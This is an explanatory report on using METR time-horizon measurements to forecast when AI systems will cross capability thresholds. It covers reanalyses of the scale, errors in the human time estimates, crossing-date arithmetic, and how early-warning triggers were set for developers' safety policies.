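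Graders' standards can also change over time. A researcher who has read a hundred designs by AI systems may expect more of the next one, or may grow used to their faults. Evaluators could control for this as school testing programmes do, by mixing old designs with new ones and having the same people grade both without knowing which model wrote them.

Weak judgement can still provide evidence of the limits of a model's ability when the software tasks no longer do. METR saw Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, although the 38 software tasks had not revealed this limit.

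Models may do much worse on ordinary work than on checkable tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons that others had extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Each ratio is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the November rate.

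Part of the difference comes from the extrapolation, because these horizons were not measured directly. Employees' requests also depend on knowledge of the company, whereas METR designs its tasks for people without such background. A constant ratio between the two horizons would matter less for early warning, because an evaluator could correct for it. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, dates forecast from METR's trend would be too early for any threshold that depends on ordinary research work. Four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether it will continue.

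### Two reanalyses of the time-horizon scale

Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve estimated from the data. Each task's difficulty in their model is

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

where t is the human time and f is a smooth curve that can rise or stay level but never fall. The family effect allows for similar tasks being unusually hard or easy together, and the task effect covers whatever remains. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The curve did better than METR's straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy.

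Their curve is close to a straight line except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which mostly affects GPT-4-era models. The two methods give almost the same result for the strongest models, so this casts little doubt on the 2026 horizons.

The relation between task length and difficulty matters more for forecasts, since nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect it to stay straight, and think another unusually flat or steep part is quite plausible. Suppose ability keeps rising at a steady rate, which now doubles the horizon every 3.6 months. If each doubling of task length beyond 30 hours adds only half as much difficulty as before, the horizon will double every 1.8 months in that range, and three doublings will take 5.4 months instead of 10.8. If each adds twice as much, three doublings will take 21.6 months.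 This illustrates the objection that equal steps on a capability scale may not represent equal progress.

The other reanalysis concerns the human times. METR treats the average of the successful attempts as a task's exact length. ErnestScribbler instead accounted throughout the calculation for the uncertainty from failed attempts, small numbers of attempts, and tasks that no person completed. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14% but barely changed the doubling time.

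A systematic error, by contrast, moved the horizons in ErnestScribbler's analysis by a factor of 2.3. This is the effect if every human time is wrong in the same direction, by about as much as people typically differ from one another on METR's tasks. An error that large is quite possible, since hiring somewhat faster or slower programmers throughout could cause it.

Such an error leaves the slope unchanged but moves the date on which the line reaches a fixed number of hours. An error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, shifts that date by about 4.3 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The error cancels out if a policy sets its threshold relative to a model on the same chart, for example at eight times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, but not if the threshold refers to something outside the chart, such as a month of a researcher's work.

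### From a trend to a crossing date

If a model's horizon is H hours, the threshold is H* hours and horizons double every D months, then

months until crossing = D × log₂(H* ÷ H)

For example, a horizon of 40 hours (about a working week) in November 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 200 hours (five working weeks) in 8.4 months, around the end of July 2027. If the human times were off by a factor of 2.3, that date would move to March or December 2027.

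The doubling time is uncertain too. METR's January estimates for recent models were 89 and 131 days, or 2.9 and 4.3 months, and each has a margin of error of its own. Suppose the true value could lie anywhere from 2.1 to 4.9 months. A threshold three doublings away is then 6 to 15 months off. The table adds the possible error in the human times, which brings the threshold 1.2 doublings closer or moves it 1.2 doublings further away:

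| Doubling time | Threshold closer than it looks | Three doublings away | Threshold further than it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3.6 months | 6 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 4.9 months | 9 months | 15 months | 21 months |

Both errors are unlikely to be at their worst together, so 4 and 21 months are extreme cases. But a developer that finishes its precautions too late has no second chance, so it should plan for something close to 4 months.

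A policy can give early warning by setting a trigger well below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 160 hours, about a month of work, the precautions take six months to build, and the developer's internal models are two months ahead of the public chart. The developer then needs eight months' notice. At the central rate, that is 2.2 doublings, which puts the trigger at about 34 hours. With the fastest doubling time and the unfavourable error in human times, it is five doublings, which puts the trigger at 5 hours.

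Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025. If horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, the precautions would be ready ten months before the developer needed them, which is a drawback of acting early. The early trigger has another advantage, because METR's tasks could measure a five-hour horizon reasonably well. In the spring of 2026 they could not reliably measure a 34-hour horizon, so a developer that relied on the central estimate would have been waiting for a result it could not reliably get from those tasks.

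All this assumes a threshold stated in hours, and no major policy has one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's horizons to predict when AI would take over coding at leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to that ability, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' own software engineers. This speedup is closer to what a threshold for automated research is meant to capture, but outsiders can't measure it without the companies' help.

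A company may have little notice before it meets a threshold, as Anthropic's experience with its "dramatic acceleration" threshold shows. In the first week of November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That same week, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's investigation of the company, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic declared the threshold met within about a month of the filing, much less than the six months the example allows for building precautions.
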